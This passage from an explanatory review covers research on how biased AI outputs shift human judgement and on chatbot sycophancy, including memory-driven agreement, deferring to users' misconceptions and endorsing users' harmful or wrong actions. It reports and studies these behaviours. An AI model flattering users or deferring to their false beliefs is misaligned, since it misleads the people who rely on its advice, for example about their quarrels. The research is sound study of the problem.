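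The more important measure is the first answer, which people gave before they saw the network's answer for that array. At baseline, 49.9% of these answers were "more sad". With the network, the share rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last. It averaged 56.3% over all six blocks, a large effect by the usual standard (d = 0.84). Copying cannot explain this, because people had not yet seen the network's answer and had instead learned its bias from earlier arrays.

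Participants may have come to see the faces as sadder, or they may have needed less evidence before answering "sad". Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence the person needs before choosing one. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, applied the theory to 290 people using two designs of decision aid. With the design that gave recommendations, people needed less evidence and their errors shifted in one direction. They were as accurate as with the other design, which was meant to help them test hypotheses, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

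Glickman and Sharot describe their result as a feedback loop that amplifies human bias. The figures rise from 53% in the first group to 65% in the network and 61% in the last group, but the people who supplied the bias were not the people who absorbed it. The first group never interacted with the network, and the last group had lost its own initial bias during the practice blocks. The last group also ended up below the network's level, and Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on that group's answers to see whether the next round would go higher. The network gave the same answers to every participant. In the example of Maya, she would have come to think worse of her friends because of strangers' complaints about their own friends.

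The experiment tested only a narrow part of emotional judgement, reading expressions at a glance. An earlier study, *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022), similarly found that when a program's estimates of other people's emotions were skewed towards the positive or the negative, viewers' impressions of those people shifted the same way. Neither study tested judgements that cannot be made from a face, such as why a friend might have cancelled dinner. They also do not show whether chatbots misread feelings in a consistent direction, which researchers have tested separately.

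### Human partners and false labels

For comparison, Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. The middle group saw 100 arrays with the first group's answers and then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then worked with the middle group's answers and did not learn any bias.

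A network differs from a human partner both in the answers it gives and in what people believe about it. To separate these two effects, Glickman and Sharot deceived two more groups of 50 people. One group worked with the network but believed it was a person, and the other worked with people's answers but believed they came from an AI. The table shows the average rise in "more sad" first answers over baseline, in percentage points, and how often people changed an answer after a disagreement.

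| Source of the answers | What people believed it was | Rise over baseline | Changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

The label mainly affected how often people immediately deferred to their partner's answer. Calling the partner an AI doubled or tripled that rate, regardless of who or what had produced the answers. The bias people learned depended more on the answers themselves, although the AI label also made it grow faster.

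The network answered "sad" 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the humans. The difference between the effects of machine and human partners may therefore partly reflect how biased each partner was. No group worked with a person whose bias was as strong and steady as the network's, and such a person might have passed on the bias almost as well.

The effect of the label may not extend to other tasks. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or humans, and the advice was wrong for half of the faces. On average, people agreed with the "AI" advice for 48.4 faces and the "human" advice for 46.9, but the difference was not significant.

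Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the advice strategically, because they agreed with 30.3 of 40 correct pieces of advice but only 17.3 of 40 incorrect ones. However, people in an earlier study judged 67% of such faces correctly without advice. At that rate, someone who ignored the advice would still agree with about 27 of the correct pieces and 13 of the incorrect ones. The advice therefore swayed people on about four faces in forty, whether it was right or wrong, and they were no more accurate overall than people without it.

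### Moving dots and unnoticed influence

In the second main experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. They had no significant bias at the start. They then worked with three simple algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always correct, a biased one overstated the percentage by 25 points on average, and a noisy one made errors about as large but in both directions.

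On each trial, people gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to put on the algorithm's estimate before seeing it. Bias was the average of the person's estimate minus the true percentage. It rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased algorithm (d = 0.28), while the noisy algorithm had no significant effect. The accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

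In follow-up studies, one group of 50 people worked with a biased algorithm for five blocks, and another group of 50 worked with an accurate one. The first group gained about one point of bias per block, while the second became more accurate at a similar rate.

People took on about 8% of the biased algorithm's 25-point bias in the short version and about a fifth in the longer one, but in the face task they had absorbed about three quarters of the network's bias by the last block. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in length and in how people answered. Still, a modest bias may well be easier to absorb because it is harder to notice. If so, a chatbot that takes Maya's side a little too often might influence her more, relative to its bias, than one that condemns Dana outright.

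Glickman and Sharot also asked people to rate how much each algorithm had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 7. People rated the accurate algorithm about a point higher than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot argue that the two actually had equal influence, so people underestimated the biased one's. But they had to put a shift in one direction and a reduction in error on a common scale, and they treated the lack of a significant difference as equality. The noisy algorithm is a more direct comparison, because people rated its influence about the same as the biased algorithm's, though only the biased one had shifted their estimates. Some people may have thought the question was about how much they had deliberately relied on each algorithm, in which case their ratings are weaker evidence of whether they were aware of its influence.

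### Who looks like a financial manager

The third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all ethnic groups make up 44% of financial managers.

One hundred people saw sets of six faces, one from each of six groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times. Half then looked at three of the generated images at a time for 1.5 seconds, 100 times. The other half looked at abstract fractal patterns instead. Finally, everyone repeated the first task. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to each group.

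| Person chosen | Before AI images | After AI images | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| White woman | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Asian man | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Asian woman | 20.2 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Black man | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Black woman | 11.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

Choices of White men rose by almost six points after the AI images and fell by about one point after the fractals (d = 0.46 for the difference). About half of the rise came from fewer choices of Asian women.

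Because the control group saw only fractals, the experiment cannot show that AI images have more influence than other images with the same mix of people, such as photographs from a business magazine. The researchers had also told participants that the images showed financial managers, and some may have treated them as information about who does the job. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the change lasts.

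*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in a larger sample of 1,881 people across three studies. Participants saw simulated output from an image generator for occupations such as physicist, then took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to infer how closely a person associates men with brilliance. Stereotypical images did not raise this bias above the level of people who had seen only objects such as DVDs, but images that reversed the stereotype lowered it. The bias was already fairly high, so there may have been little room for an increase. The test also measures an automatic association, while Glickman and Sharot measured a deliberate choice, and a person can revise a guess about who holds a job without any change in that association.

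The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people assessed AI-written CVs with help from a simulated AI system and mirrored its bias. The researchers based the system's moderate level of bias on an earlier study of three common AI systems.

### After the machine is switched off

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether people keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. In the face and dot tasks, the researchers measured bias while participants were still working with the machine. Vicente and Matute's participants played clinicians who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells, according to which colour was in the majority. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples. Its advice was always wrong on the ten samples with one particular 60–40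 mix of colours and right on the rest. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

In the second of three experiments, 98 people received no warning that the AI might be wrong. For about half of them, the AI erred by reporting the disease in healthy patients. This group misdiagnosed the critical samples 35% of the time with the AI's advice and 31% of the time afterwards, without it. For the others, the AI erred by missing the disease, and their error rate was 24% both with the advice and afterwards. Samples with the opposite mix were just as close to an even split, but the AI's advice on them was correct, and error rates never exceeded 10%. The bias faded faster in the first experiment, where the error rate among unwarned students fell from 29% to 19%. In the third, people who worked without the AI throughout made fewer errors than people who had its help, including those the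 researchers had warned that it might be wrong.

Vicente and Matute had reported the same kind of effect in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). The whole task takes about 15 minutes, so the bias was shown to persist only for minutes, far less than the ten days between Maya's first two conversations.

The experiments also show that people can know a machine makes mistakes, and roughly how often, and still repeat them. In the first, unwarned students estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, not far from the true 17%. In the second, 82% of the unwarned participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

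### From classifiers to language models

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that more closely resemble chatbot use. The 782 participants chose character traits to describe strangers from their faces, first alone and then with advice. Other people had already rated how strongly each trait was associated with women or men, so the researchers measured stereotyping as the gap between the average scores of the traits chosen for men's and women's faces.

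In two of the experiments, the advice was a description of about 30 words written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which never saw the faces. The researchers controlled the bias by giving the model three traits for each description. Descriptions based on stereotypical traits increased people's stereotyping, and counter-stereotypical descriptions reversed it. In the first of these experiments, people's answers showed 51% of the bias in the stereotypical advice and 45% of the bias in the counter-stereotypical advice.

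In the second of the four experiments, which used bare trait recommendations instead of text, the corresponding figures were 46% and 29%, and Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotypical advice is more influential. If people are more influenced by advice that agrees with them, a feedback loop would grow more easily. But people's final answers also reflect the stereotypes they started with, so the gap could arise even if both kinds of advice moved people equally far. The advice also stayed on the screen while people answered, so the experiments show that people followed it but don't show that they learned from it.

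Language models can also influence opinions without giving any advice. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues had people write about a social issue with an assistant that suggested biased endings for their sentences. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, surveys after the task showed that the attitudes of people who used the assistant had moved towards its position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the researchers say that people did not notice the influence and that warnings before or after writing made no difference.

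Warnings did reduce the errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments, perhaps because people could check the advice against the cells in front of them, which they cannot do with an opinion about the death penalty. Suspicion can still weaken a chatbot's influence when it argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT persuades people less when they believe it is politically biased.

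Reviewers have begun to cite the face and dot experiments in discussions of chatbots. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (2026), which is about mental health, lists Glickman and Sharot's work as evidence for "feedback-loop mechanisms through which AI outputs may shape human judgement". The work supports the second link in the loop, in which a machine's answers affect a person's judgement. But in all these experiments the machine's bias came from researchers, training data or other people, never from the person who absorbed it. Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, have registered a trial of that case, in which people predict political events with help from an AI that either has or lacks access to an interview about their own views.

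## Tests of chatbots: what memory does to agreement and to the reading of emotions

In the first link of the loop, Maya's notes change what the chatbot tells her. Researchers test for this by asking the same model the same question with and without information about the user, then comparing the answers.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Most of these tests use invented users, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real ones in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked an experimental chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and the chatbot kept everything in one continuous conversation.

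The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. ChatGPT rewrote the posts so that any student could plausibly have sent them, each ending with some form of "Was I wrong?" Each model answered with no other information, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile that a language model had condensed from that conversation.

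The outcome measured was agreement sycophancy, meaning an overly agreeable or flattering answer. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300, its verdicts matched the majority verdict of human annotators 81.5% of the time. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

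| Model | No context | With conversation | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in about 75% of its answers when it had a memory profile, up from 30% without one. The conversation had a much smaller effect, although it contained all the information in the profile. This may be because only the profile came with a request to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information. They did not test the request with an irrelevant profile, so the study doesn't show how much of the 45-point increase came from information about the student.

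Some models became more agreeable even when the added text had nothing to do with the student. The researchers filled the same space with unrelated conversations about factual and writing tasks, and sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For Gemini, a student's own conversation therefore added only about three points to the effect of someone else's. (Llama's figures are the least reliable, since it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers then excluded.)

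Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini also did not flatter students more when they modelled the students' personalities more accurately. On this evidence, a chatbot's instructions to treat Maya as someone it knows may do more to make it side with her than the information it has stored about her.

### Mirroring a user's politics

Jain and colleagues tested separately for perspective sycophancy, in which a model frames a subject as the user would, whether or not the user has stated an opinion. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or healthcare. Each student saw one answer written with their conversation and one without it, in random order, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their politics.

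On average, the conversation made no significant difference, but it did when the model could tell what the student's politics were. The researchers had each model guess the student's views and asked the student how accurate the guess was. When the guess was "very accurate", students rated the model's answers as closer to their own politics than when the model could not infer any views, by about 0.4 points for Claude and about 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

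These effects may be somewhat inflated because the same students rated both the guesses and the answers, and a generous rater would score both highly. The statistical model, as the researchers describe it, does not correct for this.

Still, it makes sense that a model has to know a person's viewpoint to mirror it, but not to agree with them. Many of the students had asked about coursework and revealed little about politics. Maya's notes record her opinion of Dana, so a model would not have to infer it.

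### What the notes leave out

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the remembered opinion is wrong. They used 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, two language models played a user and an assistant in a short conversation. The user stated a misconception, such as that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and held to it after the assistant politely corrected it.

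A model then answered the original multiple-choice question, given either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without any context. The table shows the results for the moral questions, in per cent.

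| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 34.6 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4 | 55.3 | 47.9 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2 | 69.8 | 61.1 | 31.8 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1 | 46.7 | 30.6 | 17.3 |

The effect was much smaller for questions about science and medicine. Models switched answers on 1.5% to 5.7% of those questions with the whole conversation, and on 2.8% to 14.4% with a memory system. In one of the fifteen combinations, MiniMax 2.5 with MemOS, memory slightly lowered the rate.

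Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to extraction, the step that turns a conversation into notes. The conversation contains both the user's mistake and the assistant's correction, but the notes often keep only the mistake. With Mem0, the switch rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had endorsed the misconception (43.7%) or firmly rejected it (42.1%). With Zep, rejection reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%, which suggests that Zep's notes preserve some of what the assistant said.

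When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. So if Maya tells the chatbot that she was unfair to Dana, her change of mind will probably appear in the notes, but if the chatbot suggests that she was unfair and she disagrees, that suggestion may well be missing from them.

How the system presents the text also affects the switching rate. When the researchers presented the whole conversation as a set of memories, without changing the words, the rate on moral questions rose from 12.6% to 21.4%. When they presented extracted notes as the memories instead, it was 31.2%.

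Memory could also pass on correct beliefs. When the user was right and the model had at first been wrong, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led the model to the right answer on about 87% of the moral questions. Giving it the whole conversation instead did so on 72%, and passed on far fewer mistakes. But these percentages are based on few questions. GPT-5.2, for example, got only about 5% of the moral questions wrong without context.

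### Good notes, badly used

In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems with two models, the small Qwen3-8B and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In three of the systems, 61% to 62% of the errors occurred because the model misused a relevant memory that the system had successfully retrieved.

In this test, DeepSeek's accuracy on factual questions fell even when it had the full dialogue, from 74% without memory to 62%. With the memory systems, it was between 56% and 63%. The two studies' results may differ because they used different kinds of conversation. In Bensal and colleagues' conversations, the assistant had corrected the user, and careless extraction could lose the correction. Xiang and colleagues mostly planted habits and preferences, which the model then treated as evidence about facts. For example, it took a user's fondness for a city as evidence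 that the city was a capital.

A stronger model can answer more accurately from the same stored notes. In one task, a remembered preference conflicted with verified evidence, as when a user's favourite laptop has worse specifications than another. Qwen3-8B answered only 26% of the questions correctly, even though a system called A-Mem supplied it with both the preference and the evidence every time. DeepSeek answered 83% correctly using the same system.

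*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. The test gave 18 models lists of four to sixteen memories about a user, each followed by a neutral question whose answer should not have depended on the user's beliefs. A model failed if it deferred to those beliefs. The median failure rate was almost 98%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 87.5% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on all of them.

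Two features of the design push these figures up. A search procedure had picked the combinations of memories and questions most likely to make models fail, and each model answered every question three times, with a single bad answer counting as a failure. If the three attempts are independent for any given question, GPT-5.2's failure rate for a single answer must be between 26% and 59%, and that of a model at the median between 72% and 98%. Because the questions were selected for causing failures, they cannot show how often ordinary conversations go wrong, although Pulipaka and colleagues consider them close to real use.

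The models failed substantially less often when the researchers removed the memories, which shows that memory contributes to the failures. The researchers also tested for leakage, in which memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another. Leakage became two to twelve times rarer when they swapped the memories for those of other test users, so the content of the memories mattered as well as their presence.

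GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in any of these tests, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

### The same falsehood fifty times

A user can also change a model's answers within one conversation, without any stored memory, by repeating a false claim. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a row to seven models.

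GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehood in 12.3% of its responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%, or four out of 5,000. The other four models were below 1.5%. GPT-3.5 accepted three of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time, so repetition alone made it less accurate. In some conversations it switched back and forth instead of moving steadily towards agreement.

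The researchers then showed each model its own mistaken responses in a new conversation. Four models corrected all of theirs, according to the University of Arizona press release *Study*, but Hedrih reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four mistakes. Starting a new conversation therefore removed much of the pressure for most models. Memory could restore some of it by carrying the user's claims into the next conversation.

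All seven models are now out of date, and GPT-3.5, which did worst, dates from 2022. Newer models may still give in to a user who argues. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers about climate after users pushed back. Counting the models that ever give in will produce a worse-looking result than measuring the share of individual responses that do, so the two results are not directly comparable.

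### Reading feelings with a profile in view

Maya's loop depends on how readily the chatbot agrees and on how it reads feelings. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined the second with an established psychological test, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding. Each question describes a short scene and asks what the person in it most likely feels. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is joy.

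The researchers gave 15 models the test with and without a description of the user, who has no connection with Kevin. They wrote two versions of each of 30 invented people, one with money, useful connections and a supportive background, and one facing hardship in the same areas. They removed nine of the test's 42 questions because at least a fifth of the human annotators thought the answer might reasonably depend on someone's background. The user's profile should therefore not have affected answers to the remaining 33.

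Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of the questions correctly without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. That is 30 correct answers without a profile and about 26 with one. Llama 3.2 90B's score fell further, from 84.9% without a profile to 64.9% with an advantaged profile and 62.2% with a disadvantaged one. Ten of the 15 models did significantly worse with both kinds of profile, though some of them lost less than one percentage point.

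Of the other five models, Qwen3 4B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4 reasoning showed no significant difference with profiles, and Qwen2.5 7B did worse only with profiles of advantaged users. GPT-OSS 20B improved from 63.6% to about 70% with either kind of profile. Fang and colleagues read the written reasoning of the models that produce it and found that most gave too much weight to the user's background, with GPT-OSS as the exception.

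Comparing advantaged with disadvantaged users isolates the effect of the profile's content, because the models were given a profile in both cases. Among the six highest-scoring models, the gap between the two groups was one to five percentage points, or less than two questions. The larger drop from no profile to any profile may partly reflect the extra text, which alone made some of the models Jain and colleagues tested more agreeable.

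In a further experiment, the researchers varied gender, age, religion and ethnicity across 81 invented users, and the models' biases differed. DeepSeek-R1 read emotions more accurately for Christian users than for Muslim ones, whereas Qwen3 4B was much more accurate for Muslim and non-binary users. The researchers also adapted a second test, in which the user asks for advice about a negative feeling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse advice to women and non-binary people than to men, while a version of Qwen3 4B that reasons before answering gave them better advice.

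Glickman and Sharot's network was consistently biased towards sadness, and people picked up that bias. Fang and colleagues' scores show how often a model was wrong, but not whether its errors favoured one emotion, so they do not establish a similar bias in chatbots. The profiles also described users' circumstances, not their opinions of other people. A chatbot that knows Maya is short of money might misread Dana's feelings, but this experiment did not test the more pressing question of whether it misreads them in the direction of Maya's complaints.

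Anthropic and DeepSeek have since replaced the models that Fang and colleagues tested. The 2026 benchmarks measure agreement and the use of preferences, so their results for newer models do not apply to the reading of emotions.

### When a memory should count

All these tests need a standard for when an answer should change with the user. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) study this using ordinary requests in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, and an assistant that remembers the preference suggests fast tracks. In their benchmark, RPEval, a model must decide whether to ignore a remembered preference, use it to support a more general answer or let it dominate the answer.

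People judged single preferences correctly 95% of the time. The four models were correct between 38% and 66% of the time, even with instructions to consider whether each memory applied. The models did worst when they should have ignored a preference. In those cases, people were correct 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38% and GPT-5 12%.

The paper's headline gap of 40% to 90% is the difference between human and model accuracy as a share of human accuracy, measured on requests with several remembered preferences. Judging one preference at a time, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 56%, a relative gap of about 40%. The gap rises to roughly 90% when every preference in the list must be judged correctly, which people did for 73% of requests and the best models for 6%. Much of that increase comes from requiring several correct judgements at once. With five independent judgements,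 93% accuracy on each gives a 70% chance of getting all of them right, and 56% accuracy gives about 6%.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst, at 6%.

In many cases, it is enough to ask whether the right answer would be different if someone else had asked. Adenine pairs with thymine in everyone's DNA, but a recipe for a vegetarian should not contain beef. Personal advice is harder because it mixes questions of fact with questions about the person. If Maya asks whether to confront Dana, the chatbot can properly use her notes to understand how hurt she is and what she has already tried, and to choose a gentle way to say something unwelcome. The notes are poor evidence of why Dana cancelled, because Maya did not know the reason.

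Jain and colleagues likewise argue that a model can adapt to how users see themselves and still give them constructive criticism. A user's profile might also justify a different verdict. One of their scenarios asks whether the user was wrong not to react more enthusiastically, and a friend would judge a very shy person more kindly. But such allowances could hardly explain a rise of 45 percentage points averaged over 38 students and ten conflicts.

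The moral questions in *Recalling Too Well* raise a related difficulty, since people may reasonably want advice that respects their own values. The benchmark mostly avoids this by using situations where people broadly agreed on the right action. Where people disagree, a test with one correct answer could not distinguish respect for the user's values from sycophancy.

### Fixes and what they cost

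The easiest remedy is to warn the model about its memories, and the results are mixed. When Bensal and colleagues added a warning that Mem0's notes might contain opinions or misconceptions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer on 26.5% of the moral questions, down from 41.0%. But its accuracy on a separate test of factual recall fell from 73.6% to 72.6%.

Xiang and colleagues' warning helped DeepSeek when memory conflicted with evidence, but made it 13% to 21% worse at using relevant memories. Asking the model "Are you sure?" usually lowered its accuracy, apparently because it stuck more firmly to the answer that memory had shaped. In RPEval, a reminder to check whether preferences applied worked no better than an ordinary prompt.

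Another approach is to withhold memories that seem irrelevant. Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories whose text closely resembled the user's question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model selected the memories instead, leakage between subjects fell from 50% to 31%, but sycophancy barely changed. This is understandable, because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is highly relevant to a question about it.

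Changing what the system stores worked better. Bensal and colleagues tried two ways of storing the assistant's side of the conversation, again with GPT-5.2 and Mem0. In one, they relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would extract notes from them too, and the switching rate on moral questions fell to 20.3%. In the other, they replaced the extracted notes with a prose summary of what both sides had said, and the rate fell to 12.8%. Both methods slightly improved factual recall. The length of the summary made little difference, so keeping the correction probably mattered more than keeping more text.

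Neither method is ready for a product. Relabelling stores the assistant's corrections in memory as the user's own opinions, which leaves a contradictory record of what the user believes. The summaries cannot reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would build up over months. Even the better method left the switching rate at about twice the 6.1% that GPT-5.2 had with the whole conversation.

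Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, has the model infer from the wording of a request how a user's preference might apply. For each interpretation, the model predicts how a user who meant it would have worded the request, and compares this with the actual wording. For example, someone who wanted sleep music with a strong beat would probably have mentioned the beat. The model ranks the interpretations by this comparison and by how plausible each one is given the user's history, then combines the two rankings.

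This approach judged every preference correctly in 24% of RPEval requests with several preferences, compared with 6.7% for the best of the simpler prompts tested. The researchers also report that it resolved about 80% of a set of failures from a large commercial assistant. By the stricter measure, it handled 73% of those cases correctly, but an ordinary prompt handled 48%.

Fang and colleagues retrained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-1.7B, on 500 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer was correct and included a statement that the user's profile was irrelevant. Gemma's score on the emotion test with profiles rose from 53.3% to 63.7%. Before retraining, it scored 5.5 points higher for privileged users than for disadvantaged ones; afterwards, it scored 2.3 points higher for disadvantaged users. Qwen's score rose by about one point, and its gap between the two groups narrowed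 from 1.7 points to 0.4. Gemma's score for following instructions fell from 59.5% to 55.4%, and Qwen's fell from 60.9% to 58.8%.

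## Experiments with one or a few conversations: beliefs, quarrels and expectations

The tests described so far examine only a chatbot's answers. The loop continues only if those answers also change the person who reads them. To test this, researchers have had people talk to an agreeable or a critical chatbot for a few minutes and then asked about their views. The experiment closest to Maya's situation is about quarrels.

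### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Their 11,587 prompts were of three kinds: requests for personal advice, posts from the Reddit forum about bad behaviour whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. The measure was

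Endorsement rate = A / (A + N)

where A is the number of answers that explicitly affirm the user's action and N the number that explicitly decline to.

Human answers to the advice questions had an endorsement rate of 39%, and the models' rate averaged about 48 percentage points higher. The models judged the user not at fault in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, which seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase.

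The formula ignores answers that take no explicit stance, which were the majority. For the median model, it counted only 885 of the 3,027 advice answers and 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful acts, although Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern with other ways of counting. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that the models had to give only a verdict on the forum posts, which left no room for mild criticism. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models their makers have since replaced, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

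In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

### Eight turns about a real quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four forum posts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

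Afterwards, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how right they had been. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their behaviour. The table shows the average rating after the agreeable replies minus the average after the critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
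| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

For the live conversations, the paper's confidence intervals imply a d of about 0.6 for feeling in the right and a little under 0.3 for willingness to repair. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people knew nothing about these beyond the text. After the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of them apologised or admitted fault after an agreeable reply, compared with three quarters after a critical one.

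The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be part of the explanation. A chatbot like this might never ask Maya what else was happening in Dana's life that month.

Neither a warm style nor a human or AI label changed how far the replies moved people's judgements. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but it did not influence them more. The adviser's agreement had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective. The label's lack of effect contrasts with the experiment with sad and happy faces, in which people deferred more often to a partner they believed was an AI.

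The experiments have no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the 1.04-point gap could have arisen because agreement made people feel more justified, because being told they had behaved unacceptably made them feel less justified, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Nobody knows who was right in the 800 real quarrels either. The results show that the chatbot influenced people, but some of those who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly so that participants' views could change. Someone with a settled grievance might be harder to sway in either direction.

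### Political opinions, with a control group

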